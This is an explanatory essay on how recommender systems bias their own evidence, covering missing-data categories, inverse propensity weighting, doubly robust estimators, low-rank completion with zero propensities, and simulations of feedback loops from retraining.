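# When a System's Own Outputs Decide Which of Its Predictions Get Checked

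## How a system comes to choose its own evidence

A recommender system predicts which films, songs or products a person will like and shows that person the ones with the highest predictions. It learns from what people then click, buy, rate or watch to the end. But people mostly respond to what they are shown, so the system's predictions influence which of those predictions get tested. If the system ranks a film low, few people watch it, and the service gets little evidence on whether the low rank was right.

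The same thing happens outside entertainment. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point to lenders, who learn about repayment only from people who got a loan, and to predictive policing software, which records crime only where officers patrol. Statisticians treat these as missing-data problems, and much of the vocabulary for describing them comes from statistics.

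### A table with most of its cells empty

Film ratings can be arranged in a table with one row for each user and one column for each film. Each cell holds an entry, which is a fact that somebody could observe. In this table, an entry is the rating that the user would give the film, and it has a value even if nobody ever sees it. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, arrange rating data this way and add a second table of the same shape, with a 1 where the service has the rating and a 0 where it doesn't. That 1 or 0 is the observation indicator. The propensity of an entry is the probability that its indicator is 1.

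*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan et al., 2016) uses a toy example with two groups of users. Horror lovers give every horror film 5 stars and every romance 1 star, romance lovers do the reverse, and both groups give dramas a 3. Users in the example mostly rate films they like. The service therefore collects many 5s and very few 1s, and the average of those ratings greatly overstates how much its users would like the catalogue as a whole.

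A service sometimes knows the propensities because it set them, as when an advertising system picks advertisements with fixed odds. When viewers pick their own films, somebody has to estimate the propensities from the pattern of full and empty cells.

Schnabel and colleagues also assume positivity, the condition that every entry has a propensity above zero. Inverse propensity weighting, the usual correction for selective data, weights each observed entry by 1/propensity, so it cannot account for entries that have no chance of being observed. The condition fails easily. Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Nearest Neighbors*, describe users who rate a common core of films and otherwise only titles in their favourite genres, which leaves every other entry with a propensity of zero. Their method can still estimate such an entry from the ratings of users who did rate the film,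 but it assumes that the missing user's tastes are a weighted combination of those other users' tastes, which nobody can verify directly.

An AI system's claims fit the same kind of table, with questions as rows and claims as columns, because each claim is true or false whether or not anybody checks it. People fill in a cell only when they check the claim, and the system's wording, citations or expressed confidence can make them more or less likely to check.

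Uneven checking can reverse a result. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) compares two families of language models, DeepSeek and Qwen, on the same mathematics questions. An automatic scorer put DeepSeek 7.9 percentage points behind. After judges rechecked selected answers, DeepSeek was 6 to 7 points ahead, depending on which judges were used. But 70 DeepSeek answers were candidates for rechecking, compared with 24 from Qwen, so the reversal combines the effect of changing the grader with the effect of choosing which answers to recheck.

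### Why a cell is empty

How much harm the blanks do depends on how they came about. The standard classification goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin, who defined "missing at random" in 1976. According to *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013), his paper did not mention "missing completely at random", which is now the first of the three categories. The names mislead almost everyone at first, so the same film will serve as an example for all three. Suppose 60% of a service's subscribers would like it.

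**Missing completely at random.** The service picks subscribers by lottery and asks them about the film, and they all answer. Whether a cell is filled doesn't depend on whether the subscriber liked the film, so the share of likes among the answers will be 60%, give or take sampling error.

Ratings can be **missing at random, given recorded facts** such as age. Suppose the service has recorded everyone's age. Half its subscribers are under 30, and 80% of them like the film, compared with 40% of the older half. Half of the younger subscribers rate the film and only a tenth of the older ones do, but within each age group, who rates it is random. The raw average is 73%, above the true 60%. The averages within the two groups are still right, and because the groups are the same size, averaging 80% and 40% gives the correct 60%.

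**Missing not at random.** Age now makes no difference, but half of the subscribers who like the film rate it, while only a tenth of those who dislike it do. About 34% of subscribers leave a rating, and 88% of those ratings are likes. Whether a subscriber's rating is missing depends on what the rating would be, even after accounting for everything on record, so grouping subscribers by age can't recover the true share who like the film, which is 60%.

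This last case can't be identified from the recorded ratings. They would be exactly the same for a different film that 88% of all subscribers like and a random 34% of them rate. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) notes that analysts can't test Rubin's condition, but rely on it because it is the weakest simple condition under which they can ignore the process that produced the blanks and still draw correct conclusions.

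The category also depends on which other variables are recorded. If the service in the second example had never recorded ages, the same ratings from the same people would be missing not at random. In *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define missingness at random relative to a particular set of variables. They also show that adding a variable can break a condition that held without it. Income was such a variable in their analysis of a Stockholm health survey, and including it moved the estimated effects towards zero.

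Direct evidence suggests that ratings are not missing at random. Marlin and colleagues asked users of LaunchCast, Yahoo's online radio service, whether their opinion of a song affected their choice to rate it, and 65% said it did. About 94% said they rated songs they loved "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt indifferent about. The exact percentages deserve little weight because they come from listeners who chose to join the study and reported their own habits. Still, the pattern indicates that strong opinions, whether positive or negative, are more likely to be recorded than mild ones.

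### Three sources of selection

The LaunchCast answers concern what listeners choose to do. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, a 2020 survey of the field by Chen, Dong and colleagues, reserves the term "selection bias" for this part of the problem, where people are free to choose which items to rate. The service causes a second part by deciding which items to show. A third arises when engineers retrain the system on the data that result from the listeners' and the service's choices.

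In practice these sources mix. Agarwal and colleagues observe that sports fans are more likely than other people to watch a sports documentary, and that someone who searches for Grand Canyon trails will see advertisements for hiking boots rather than wedding shoes. A person's tastes and the system's guesses about those tastes both affect which cells are filled. Three terms help to separate these effects.

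*Exposure bias* is the error that arises because people can respond only to what the system showed them. It is a problem with the blanks. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Inference for Recommendation*, write a recorded response as a product, Y = O × R, where O is 1 if the person saw the item and R is 1 if the item suits them. A click requires both. A missing click may mean that the person saw the item and passed it over, or that they would have loved it and never came across it. Engineers who treat every missing click as a dislike will teach the system to mark down whatever it has been hiding. (Usage in the literature is loose: Chen and colleagues found parts of the same problem under the names "previous model bias" and "user-selection bias".)

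*Algorithmic confounding* is the mixing of people's own preferences with the system's influence in the data the system collects. When a viewer picks the thriller at the top of the list, the choice reflects both the viewer's taste and the list, but the log records only a click. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, argue that this makes it hard to infer preferences from the log without accounting for the recommendations. *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation toolkit, associates the term with training on such data, but Chaney and colleagues point out that the problem also affects testing. If engineers test a new recommender on records that an old one helped to produce, the results favour recommenders that resemble the old one.

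A *feedback loop* is a cycle in which a system's outputs shape the data on which it is next trained or judged. According to Pagan and colleagues, retraining creates a loop through the model only if the new training data depend on the system's decisions. A service that retrains every night on ratings of films chosen at random has no such loop, and neither does one that shows only thrillers but never updates its model, although the second has plenty of exposure bias. *Theoretical Modeling of the Iterative Properties of User Discovery* (Khenissi, Boujelbene and Nasraoui, 2020) describes exposure bias as the loop's bias in a single fixed round. It also tracks a user's "blind spot" over many rounds, meaning the groups of items that would suit the user but that the user has never seen. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) adds that repeated rounds compound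 even small distortions.

Pagan and colleagues describe four other feedback loops, some of which don't fit well with the picture of a table with fixed contents. Recommended news can shift a reader's opinions, and a higher interest rate can push a borrower into default. In these cases, the system changes the value in the cell as well as the chance of seeing it. A system can also lose whole rows, as when people with foreign accents stop using a voice assistant that misunderstands them.

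### Two films

A small example shows the loop in isolation. Suppose 60% of viewers like film A and 60% like film B. The service shows each film five times. By luck, A gets 4 likes and B gets 2, so the service estimates that 80% of viewers like A and 40% like B. From then on, it shows only whichever film has the higher average, a policy computer scientists call greedy.

The effect of A's early luck soon fades. After 100 more showings, A has about 64 likes out of 105, or 61%, and after 1,000 more it is within a fraction of a point of 60%. B stays at 2 likes out of 5, or 40%, because the service no longer shows it. The service would show B again only if a long run of dislikes pulled A below 40%, and the chance of that ever happening is about 2%.

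An inspector would find little wrong in the service's records. The service predicts that 60% of A's viewers will like the film, and 60% of them consistently do. Its one bad prediction, which is off by 20 points, is for the film that nobody sees, so the records contain no viewer responses that would reveal the error.

A greedy policy always picks the option with the highest recorded average, so only that option gets new data. With two options, the lower of the two recorded averages can therefore never rise, a fact that *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) uses in a proof. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) proves that a greedy policy choosing between equally good options eventually settles on one of them for good. If the options are unequal, it may settle on the worse one. An exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) has students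 show that after the initial trials a greedy policy abandons one of two options with a probability at least proportional to the gap between their true averages.

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that when options with good records get more trials, the recorded averages are too low in expectation. With more than two options, the proof needs a further condition, which the common policies meet. The bias arises because an option that starts with good luck gets more trials, which pull its average back toward the true value, while one that starts with bad luck gets few or none, so its average stays too low.

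They worked out a very small case exactly. The service shows films A and B once each, then gives a third showing to the leader, with A winning ties. If *a* and *b* are the true shares of likes for A and B, the expected error in A's average is −½·*a*(1 − *a*)·*b*, and in B's it is −½·*b*(1 − *b*)(1 − *a*). With both shares at 60%, the expected averages are 52.8% for A and 55.2% for B, which are both too low even though every response was read correctly.

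If the service instead chooses between the films by coin toss in one showing out of ten, and shows the leader in the other nine, B gets one showing in twenty while A leads. B's propensity rises from zero to 5%, so positivity holds again.

| Further showings | A, leader only | B, leader only | A, one in ten random | B, one in ten random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| 100 | 61% | 40% | 61% | 50% |
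| 1,000 | 60% | 40% | 60% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |

These figures are for a case where each film gets likes at exactly its true rate and A stays ahead. In a real run, B would probably overtake A at some point. The service would then show B 95% of the time, which would correct B's estimate faster.

The random showings do not immediately remove the bias from the plain averages. Nie and colleagues' proof also covers this mixed policy, and *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias remains even if a bad start reduces later sampling without stopping it. In the paper's example, a learner takes two draws from a source with a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner then takes ten more draws if the first two average above zero, and one more otherwise. The expected final average is −0.14, and about 59% of learners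 end up below zero. The bias fades as draws accumulate, which happens slowly for an option with a poor start.

One way to avoid this is to tally the coin-toss showings separately. In 1,000 showings, about 50 of them go to each film, whatever its earlier record, so the share of likes among those 50 is an unbiased estimate, though a rough one, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Chen and colleagues say the main drawback of random data is that some people see things the system expects them to dislike. That loses no likes in this example, because the films are equally good. If only 40% of viewers in fact liked B, showing it 50 times in 1,000 would lose the service about ten likes.

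## Film, music and shopping ratings: estimating what nobody rated

Two public datasets let researchers compare the ratings people choose to give with the ratings they give when somebody else picks the items. Nobody retrained a recommender between ratings in either dataset, so they show the effect of selection without a feedback loop.

### Songs and coats

The larger dataset, Yahoo! R3, comes from the LaunchCast study. In August and September 2006, after the survey questions, Marlin and colleagues gave each participant thirty-second clips of ten songs drawn at random from a fixed set of 1,000 and asked them to rate each song from one to five stars. The dataset contains 54,000 of these random ratings, from 5,400 listeners, and about 300,000 ratings that 15,400 listeners had chosen to enter themselves. The self-selected ratings cover about 2% of the possible listener-song pairs. *Matrix Completion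 under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism* (2018) reports that the share of missing ratings ranges from 64% for the most-rated song to 99.6% for the least-rated.

Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for randomly selected songs than for songs people chose to rate. For *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias*, Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2024) created a complete table of ratings to resemble Yahoo! R3, with 51.5% ones, 25.3% twos, 15.0% threes, 5.5% fours and 2.8% fives, an average of 1.83 stars. Most people seem to dislike most songs, but an ordinary log of ratings doesn't show this.

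Marlin and colleagues checked whether listeners were simply harsher in the survey than in daily use. In about 1,700 cases the same person had rated the same song both ways, and the two ratings agreed well. The researchers point out that the gap alone doesn't prove that ratings are missing not at random. LaunchCast played more of what a listener had already rated highly, and if that were the only cause of the gap, the blanks would depend on recorded ratings. They rely on both the gap and the listeners' own statements that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. The random ratings aren't fully random, since all 1,000 songs already had at least 500 ratings and the listeners had volunteered.

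Schnabel and colleagues built the second dataset, Coat, by paying 290 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to browse a mock web shop with 300 coats. Each worker looked for the coat they would most like to buy, then rated 24 coats they had explored and 16 that the researchers picked at random. *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2019) plots the ratings from both datasets and shows that, in each, the self-selected ratings are distributed very differently from the random ones.

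Coat is small, and some of its random picks (an expected 8% or so) repeat coats the worker had already rated. *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026) removes those repeats before testing and warns that the small number of users still limits what the results can support. Researchers still use both datasets, recently in *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026), because so few others include random ratings.

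### Weighting each rating by its rarity

Suppose a service wants to know how far its predictions are, on average, from the ratings people would give. Let *e* be the error on one entry in the table, for example the number of stars by which the prediction misses. The target is the average of *e* over all *N* entries, most of which have no recorded rating. The naive estimate is the average of *e* over the rated entries.

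Inverse propensity weighting replaces that with

(1/*N*) × the sum of *e*/*p* over the observed entries,

where *p* is the entry's propensity. Schnabel and colleagues prove in two lines that this is unbiased. Let *O* be the observation indicator, so that each entry in the table adds *O* × *e*/*p* to the sum. *O* is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, which makes the expected addition *p* × *e*/*p* = *e*. Summing over the table and dividing by *N* gives the true average error. The proof uses nothing except each entry's own propensity, so it still holds if observations depend on each other, as when someone who rates one song on an album goes on to rate the rest.

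Weights can correct the ratings of the film that 60% of subscribers like. Half of the subscribers who like it rate it, but only a tenth of those who dislike it do, so out of 1,000 subscribers the service can expect 300 likes and 40 dislikes, which is 88% likes. Each like has a propensity of 1/2 and counts twice, while each dislike has a propensity of 1/10 and counts ten times. The weighted totals are 600 likes and 400 dislikes, which gives the true 60%. This works only because the service is assumed to know how the chance of rating depends on the rating itself.

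The drawback of this weighting is higher variance. A single entry's contribution has variance *e*²(1 − *p*)/*p*, which is *e*² when the propensity *p* is 1/2 and 99*e*² when it is 1/100. In the film example, the number of recorded dislikes will typically be within about 6 of the expected 40. Each recorded dislike counts ten times, so the estimated number of detractors will typically be off by up to about 60.

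The weighted counts also may not add up to the number of people. If 46 detractors happen to rate the film instead of 40, the weighted counts are 600 likes and 460 dislikes, or 1,060 opinions from 1,000 people. The self-normalized estimate divides by the sum of the weights, here 1,060, instead of by *N*, which gives 57% likes and 43% dislikes. It has a small bias but often a lower variance. In one of Schnabel and colleagues' tests, the standard deviation fell from 0.031 to 0.012.

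### A test with known answers

For those tests, Schnabel and colleagues needed a table in which they knew every entry. They started with MovieLens 100K, a public set of 100,000 film ratings, filled the gaps using a standard prediction method, and adjusted the result to give a realistic spread of stars. Then they hid most of the table, revealing 5% of entries on average. Four- and five-star ratings were the most likely to be revealed. Each star below four divided that probability by four, so a one-star rating was 1/64 as likely to be revealed as a four-star one.

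Two of the artificial predictors were right about almost everything. The first predicted five stars for some films the user would give one star. The second made the same number of mistakes, but it predicted five stars for films the user would give four. The first predictor's mistakes were therefore four times as large.

| | True average error | Naive estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
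| Ones predicted as fives | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Fours predicted as fives | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The naive estimate ranks the worse predictor well ahead of the better one. The worse predictor errs only on one-star ratings, which rarely appear, so the naive average shrinks its error to about a ninth of its true size. The better predictor errs on ratings that appear often, so the naive average inflates its error to more than six times its true size. Collecting more ratings in the same way would only make the service more certain of the wrong ranking.

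The weighted estimates in the table are averages over 50 random draws, and they used the exact propensities, which a service rarely has. Schnabel and colleagues repeated the experiment with estimated propensities of declining quality. The weighted estimates of accuracy never did worse than the naive ones in that experiment, but the rule that hid the ratings was the kind that their method for estimating propensities assumes.

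### Training on weighted ratings

The same weights can be used in training. Matrix factorization, a standard way to predict ratings, gives every user and every item a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Training normally chooses the numbers that minimize the total error on the observed ratings. The weighted version divides each error by the entry's propensity before summing them.

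Schnabel and colleagues trained both versions on the self-selected ratings and tested them on the random ones. Weighting lowered the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989 on Yahoo! R3 and from 1.202 to 1.093 on Coat.

The two sets of propensities came from different places. For Coat, the researchers predicted them from recorded facts, such as the worker's age group and the coat's colour. For Yahoo! R3, they used Bayes' rule:

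P(observed | *r* stars) = P(*r* stars | observed) × P(observed) / P(*r* stars).

The log contains the data for every term on the right-hand side except the denominator, which is the share of *r*-star ratings in the whole table, including unseen entries. The researchers set aside 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate that share, so the larger of the two gains required some random data.

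Huang and colleagues compared several kinds of propensity on the same datasets. The mean squared errors below are for versions they trained the same way.

| What the propensity depends on | Random ratings needed | Yahoo! R3 | Coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | no | 1.830 | 1.292 |
| Item's popularity | no | 1.943 | 1.228 |
| Hidden factors, learned from who rated what | no | 1.788 | 1.160 |
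| Number of stars | yes | 0.989 | 1.173 |
| Item and number of stars | yes | 0.981 | 1.140 |

On Yahoo! R3, weighting helped much only when the propensities used random ratings, and weighting by popularity was worse than not weighting at all. Given the shares of stars that Huang and colleagues report, predicting the average of 1.83 stars for every listener and every song would give a mean squared error of about 1.11. Unweighted factorization does far worse than this because it learned from a log full of fours and fives. The best weighted version in the table does about 11% better than the constant prediction. The weights seem mainly to correct the overall level of the predictions, and a small random sample could probably make much of that correction by itself.

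The Coat results are closer together, and the choice of model mattered as much there as the choice of weights. An unweighted neural network in the same comparison scored 1.139. Huang and colleagues' full method, which also changes the order in which training updates the numbers, scored 1.102.

### Combining weights with guesses

Another way to deal with a blank is to guess what belongs in it. A second model can learn to predict the error *e* from the observed entries and supply a guess *ê* for every entry in the table. If the guesses are bad, so is the average. The doubly robust estimator starts with the guesses and uses the weights to correct them:

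(1/*N*) × the sum, over all entries, of *ê* + *O* × (*e* − *ê*)/*p̂*,

where *p̂* is the estimated propensity. For an unobserved entry the second term is zero and the guess stands. For an observed entry, the estimator adds the amount by which the guess was wrong, scaled up to stand in for similar entries that nobody saw.

The name comes from what happens when one of the two ingredients is wrong. Since *O* is 1 with the true probability *p*, the expected mistake on one entry is

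(*e* − *ê*) × (*p*/*p̂* − 1).

The doubly robust estimator's bias is zero if either the guessed error or the estimated propensity is right. If both are wrong, the bias is the product of the two mistakes. Suppose the true error is 1 star, the guessed error is 0.5 stars, and the true propensity is 80% of the estimated one. Weighting alone would understate the error by 0.2 stars on average, and the doubly robust estimator would understate it by 0.1.

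*TDR-CL* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) compared these methods on completed MovieLens 100K ratings with six artificial predictors. The naive estimate of a predictor's error was off by 3% to 14%. Guessing alone was the worst method for every predictor, off by 14% to 62%. Weighting was off by 1% to 7%, and the doubly robust estimator by 1% to 4%. The paper's own version of the doubly robust estimator, which uses the propensities to adjust the guesses before combining the two, was off by 0.3% to 3%.

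They also prove that the doubly robust estimator's variance still grows without limit as propensities approach zero, although it is no higher than that of plain weighting when the guesses and propensities are both accurate.

### Where weighting fails

If the estimated propensity is wrong, it no longer cancels the true one, and the proof of unbiasedness fails. Each entry contributes *e* × *p*/*p̂* on average instead of *e*, where *p* is the true propensity and *p̂* is the estimate. An entry with a true propensity of 1% and an estimate of 2% counts for half of what it should. If the estimate is 0.5%, the entry counts double, and its weight of 200 adds a lot of noise. Because underestimates add both bias and noise, engineers often set a floor under the estimates, which is called clipping. A floor of 2% limits every weight to 50 but introduces some bias. Schnabel and colleagues' error bound supports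 clipping, since it implies that overestimating small propensities can help.

*Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion* (2019) describes a way to estimate the propensities without random ratings. It uses the table showing which ratings exist, which has no blanks because the service always knows whether it has a rating. If a few underlying patterns explain most of that table, a program can estimate every propensity from it. In that paper's experiments, the resulting predictions were at least as accurate as those based on propensities from extra information about users and items. However, Huang and colleagues' hidden-factor propensities follow a similar idea, and on Yahoo! R3 they barely improved on no weighting.

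Unrecorded causes of selection are harder to deal with, because the estimated propensities can pass every available check and still give the wrong answer. In the earlier example, younger subscribers like a film more than older ones do, and half of the younger group rate it, compared with a tenth of the older group. If the service never recorded ages, its best estimate of everybody's propensity is 30%, which is exactly right on average. Every rating then gets the same weight, so the weighted average is the raw 73% instead of the true 60%. A model that fills in the missing ratings would learn from the same data and also arrive at 73%, so the doubly robust estimator fails too. *PUID* (Li, 2026) sets out the general result that a hidden cause of this kind biases both estimators, even if the service has perfectly estimated the propensities given everything on record.

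One response is to accept a range of answers. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes methods that assume a limit on how far the true propensity can be from the estimated one, then train the model against the worst case within that limit. In the example, 1,000 subscribers would leave about 220 likes and 80 dislikes. Suppose the service assumes that every true propensity is between 10% and 50%, so that each rating stands for between 2 and 10 people. The likes then stand for at least 440 people and the dislikes for at least 160, which leaves at most 840 for the likes. The share who like the film is therefore between 44% and 84%. This range contains the true share but is too wide to be very useful.

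Li objects that a single limit for everybody will be too loose for users with detailed profiles and too tight for users with sparse ones, and so sets a separate limit for each user-item pair. The size of each limit depends on how well the recorded features predict which items the user sees. Linking the two is an assumption about causes nobody recorded. The other remedy in the literature is to add ratings of randomly chosen items, which is expensive but removes the need to guess the hidden causes.

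Finally, some propensities are zero. If nobody who dislikes a film ever rates it, the self-normalized estimate will be 100% likes, however many subscribers the service has. Clipping doesn't help, because a floor changes the weights only of entries that somebody has observed. The doubly robust estimator will use the second model's predictions for those people, with no correction. *N²* (2025), a software package for filling in tables, gives staggered adoption as a common example from outside entertainment. Places adopt a policy at different times and never drop it, so once a place has adopted the policy, nobody can observe how it would have fared without it.

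### Entries that nobody could have observed

Agarwal and colleagues handle zero propensities by making assumptions about the ratings instead of about who rates what. They mainly assume that the table of expected ratings has low rank, meaning that a few hidden factors for each user and each film account for those ratings. Actual ratings are the expected ratings plus independent noise.

In the simplest case, with one factor, each user and each film has one number, and the expected rating is the product of the two. Suppose a critic rates every film, while a subscriber watches dramas but never horror.

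| | Drama | Horror film |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | 4 | 2 |
| Subscriber | 2 | ? |

The last cell has a propensity of zero, quite possibly because the subscriber would hate the film. But the subscriber rated the drama half as high as the critic did. If one factor explains the whole table, every rating by the subscriber must be half of the critic's, so the missing rating is ½ × 2 = 1 star. Working by columns gives the same answer, because the critic rated the horror film half as high as the drama, and half of the subscriber's 2 is 1. This method uses no weights, so it doesn't matter how unlikely the observation was.

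The example also shows how the method could go wrong. If tastes had two factors, the subscriber might be bored by dramas but love horror, and the same three ratings would be compatible with the missing rating being a 5. Noise in the ratings could also change the estimate. If the critic had been in a bad mood and given the drama 3 stars, the subscriber's share would be 2/3 and the estimate would be 1.3.

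The full method, synthetic nearest neighbors, therefore uses many critics and many dramas. To estimate one missing rating, the program looks for anchor rows, which are users who rated the target film, and anchor columns, which are films the target user rated. Every anchor user must have rated every anchor film. The program removes the weaker patterns from that block of ratings as noise. It then finds the weighted combination of anchor users that best reproduces the target user's ratings of the anchor films, and applies those weights to the anchor users' ratings of the target film. No anchor user has to resemble the target user, because the weights can be negative.

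The method allows selection to depend on the hidden factors in any way. A rule that hid every film with an expected rating below 3 would be acceptable. But selection can't depend on the noise, the part of a rating that the factors don't explain. Suppose someone who doesn't usually like musicals unexpectedly loves one and rates it for that reason. If this happens often, the recorded ratings of musicals by such people will be too high, and so will the estimates built on them. Agarwal and colleagues call this assumption "fundamentally untestable". The LaunchCast answers give some reason to doubt it, since a listener's opinion of a song includes any surprise.

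The method assumes that the target user's tastes are a combination of the anchor users' tastes, and that the target film's qualities are a combination of the anchor films' qualities. The second assumption is the weak point in the drama example, because a combination of users that reproduces somebody's taste in dramas may not work for horror. Even a good fit on the anchor films can't show that the combination carries over to a different kind of film, though a poor fit would be a warning sign.

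The anchors also have to exist, which is harder when ratings are sparse. Listeners in Yahoo! R3 rated about 20 of the 1,000 songs on average, and two people who each picked 20 songs at random would share fewer than one on average. Real listeners overlap more because they tend to rate the same popular songs, and Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work that found large blocks of shared ratings in Coat and MovieLens 100K. Even so, their guarantees need a lot of data. In the case they work out in most detail, halving the guaranteed error takes about four times as many anchor users and sixteen times as many anchor films.

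Their simulations test the method on artificial tables with known answers. In the first comparison, they revealed entries in three ways. The first was completely at random, the second used probabilities that depended on the ratings, and the third gave some entries no chance of being revealed. The rival methods, which included standard corrections for selection, did much worse in the second case. In the third, synthetic nearest neighbors still had the lowest average error, though its results varied more from run to run.

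A second simulation checked the method's 90% confidence intervals, which contained the true value close to 90% of the time. But it hid only one entry in each table, and the researchers gave the program the correct number of factors, so it provides little evidence about tables as empty as Yahoo! R3. In a third simulation, with staggered adoption, a method designed for that pattern matched synthetic nearest neighbors in one setting and did modestly better in the other. All of these tables were built to have low rank, which is the method's main assumption, so the simulations show that the method works when that assumption is true. It is still an open question whether real tastes in music or coats satisfy it.

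### Blanks as evidence

Which films a person has rated is evidence of their tastes, as well as a source of distortion that weighting tries to remove. If someone has rated forty horror films and no romances, we can infer something about their tastes without seeing the scores. In *Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) use this information by fitting two low-rank models together, one for the ratings and one for who rated what, that share some hidden factors. They leave the amount of sharing open because some factors affect only one of the two. For example, a film's cinematography may influence how people rate it, while its absence from a streaming service influences only whether they rate it.

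On MovieLens 100K, the data favoured a lot of sharing. The joint model's typical prediction error was more than 0.02 stars lower than any alternative's, a difference the researchers consider substantial for a dataset of that size. Inverse propensity weighting did slightly worse than a standard method that ignores selection. The researchers attribute this to the low observation rate of about 9%, which makes the estimated propensities small and the weights unstable. In their simulations, weighting had a slight advantage only when data were plentiful.

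That ranking doesn't contradict the Yahoo! R3 results, because the two tests measure different things. The MovieLens test uses ratings that users chose to give, held back from training. A method can predict those better and still be wrong about the films people avoid, which are the ones weighting is meant to represent. Testing the joint model on randomly assigned items would better measure its accuracy on those films.

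One observation can also prevent another. In *Statistical Inference for Matching Decisions via Matrix Completion under Dependent Missingness*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2025) study tables that fill up through matching, such as records of how accurately baseball umpires call games for different teams. An umpire can work only one game a day, so filling one cell rules out others in the same row. They prove that, for large low-rank tables, the error still shrinks with the number of observations at the same rate as if the entries had been sampled independently. Their proof assumes that the matchings are drawn at random. If a league instead sent its best umpires to the most difficult teams, that selection would be a bigger problem than the dependence between cells.

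## Recommenders retrained on the behaviour they produced

The song and coat ratings involved no retraining, but a working service regularly retrains its recommender on people's latest choices. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that recommendations drive about 80% of viewing on Netflix, so most of Netflix's evidence about its subscribers' tastes comes from choices that its own software influenced.

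### One turn of the loop

The loop has five steps:

1. A model scores each item for each user by how likely the user is to click, buy or watch it.
2. The service ranks the items by score and shows the top of the list.
3. The user chooses something, usually from near the top, because the first few places get more attention whatever is in them.
4. The service logs the choice.
5. Engineers retrain the model on the longer log, and the new scores produce the next list.

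*Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how the log biases the model. A machine-learning researcher has a 90% chance of coming across a given paper in their own field and a 60% chance of coming across a given physics paper. They have an 80% chance of citing any paper they see from either field, so the log will show citations to 72% of the machine-learning papers and 48% of the physics papers. A model trained on that log will score physics papers lower, although the researcher finds both kinds equally useful, and a citation tool using those scores will show fewer of them. Gupta and colleagues prove, for a simplified model with a few categories of item, that the error then grows with each round of retraining, and faster for the categories people see less.

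Ratings on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, may show a trace of this process. New users rate 15 films before the site personalizes their recommendations. In *Correcting the User Feedback-Loop Bias for Recommendation Systems*, Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021) plotted the average of users' first ratings, second ratings and so on. The average for the 16th rating was well above those for the first 15, and later averages drifted down, perhaps because the site recommends its best matches first. But no comparison group kept rating random films, so part of the jump could come from people starting to look for films they already knew they liked.

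### A simulated community

The term *algorithmic confounding* comes from Chaney and colleagues, who built an artificial community to study repeated retraining. It has 100 users with fixed tastes. Ten new items arrive in each round, and every user picks exactly one item per round, never the same one twice. Each item has a true value for each user, and the user can see 98% of that value, on average, before choosing. The user picks the item with the highest

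rank^(−0.8) × visible value,

where rank is the item's place in the recommended list. An item in second place counts for 57% of its visible value, and one in tenth place for 16%. Suppose a user sees a value of 0.9 in the third item and 0.5 in the first. The 0.9 shrinks to 0.37, so the user picks the first item, and the log records a preference for it.

The researchers tried six recommenders. One ranks items by popularity, one matches item attributes to each user's profile (content filtering), one uses matrix factorization, and one relies on the choices of a user's social contacts. The other two, included for comparison, are a random order and an ideal recommender with access to every true value. The results are averages over ten communities, each generated from a different random seed.

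The simulation had two versions. In the first, users chose from randomly ordered new items for 50 rounds, the recommenders trained once on those choices, and users then received recommendations for another 50 rounds. In the second, the random phase lasted ten rounds, and the recommenders retrained after each of the remaining 90.

To measure homogenization, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the user the recommender ranked as most similar. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen, a ratio called the Jaccard index. If two users have each chosen 20 items and share five, the index is 5/35, or 14%. Some overlap is desirable, since people with similar tastes should often like the same things, so the researchers subtracted the overlap the same users would have had under ideal recommendations. If the two users would have shared three items under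 ideal recommendations, that index would be 3/37, or 8%, and the excess would be about 6 percentage points.

After a single training, the excess overlap was small and soon disappeared. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made similar users' behaviour more alike than their tastes justified, and the excess kept growing. The same was true of users paired at random. Among these pairs, the popularity ranking had the largest effect and content filtering the smallest. The results for single and repeated training aren't fully comparable, because the recommenders trained once had learned from 50 rounds of choices they hadn't influenced, while the others had started from ten.

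The evidence on utility, the value that users got from their choices, is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Users whose choices had converged most with their neighbour's tended to fall furthest short of the value they would have got from ideal recommendations. That could happen without one causing the other, since a model that describes someone's unusual tastes badly might both serve them poorly and group them with other people. Falling short of ideal recommendations, which no service could provide, also doesn't mean that users would be better off with none.

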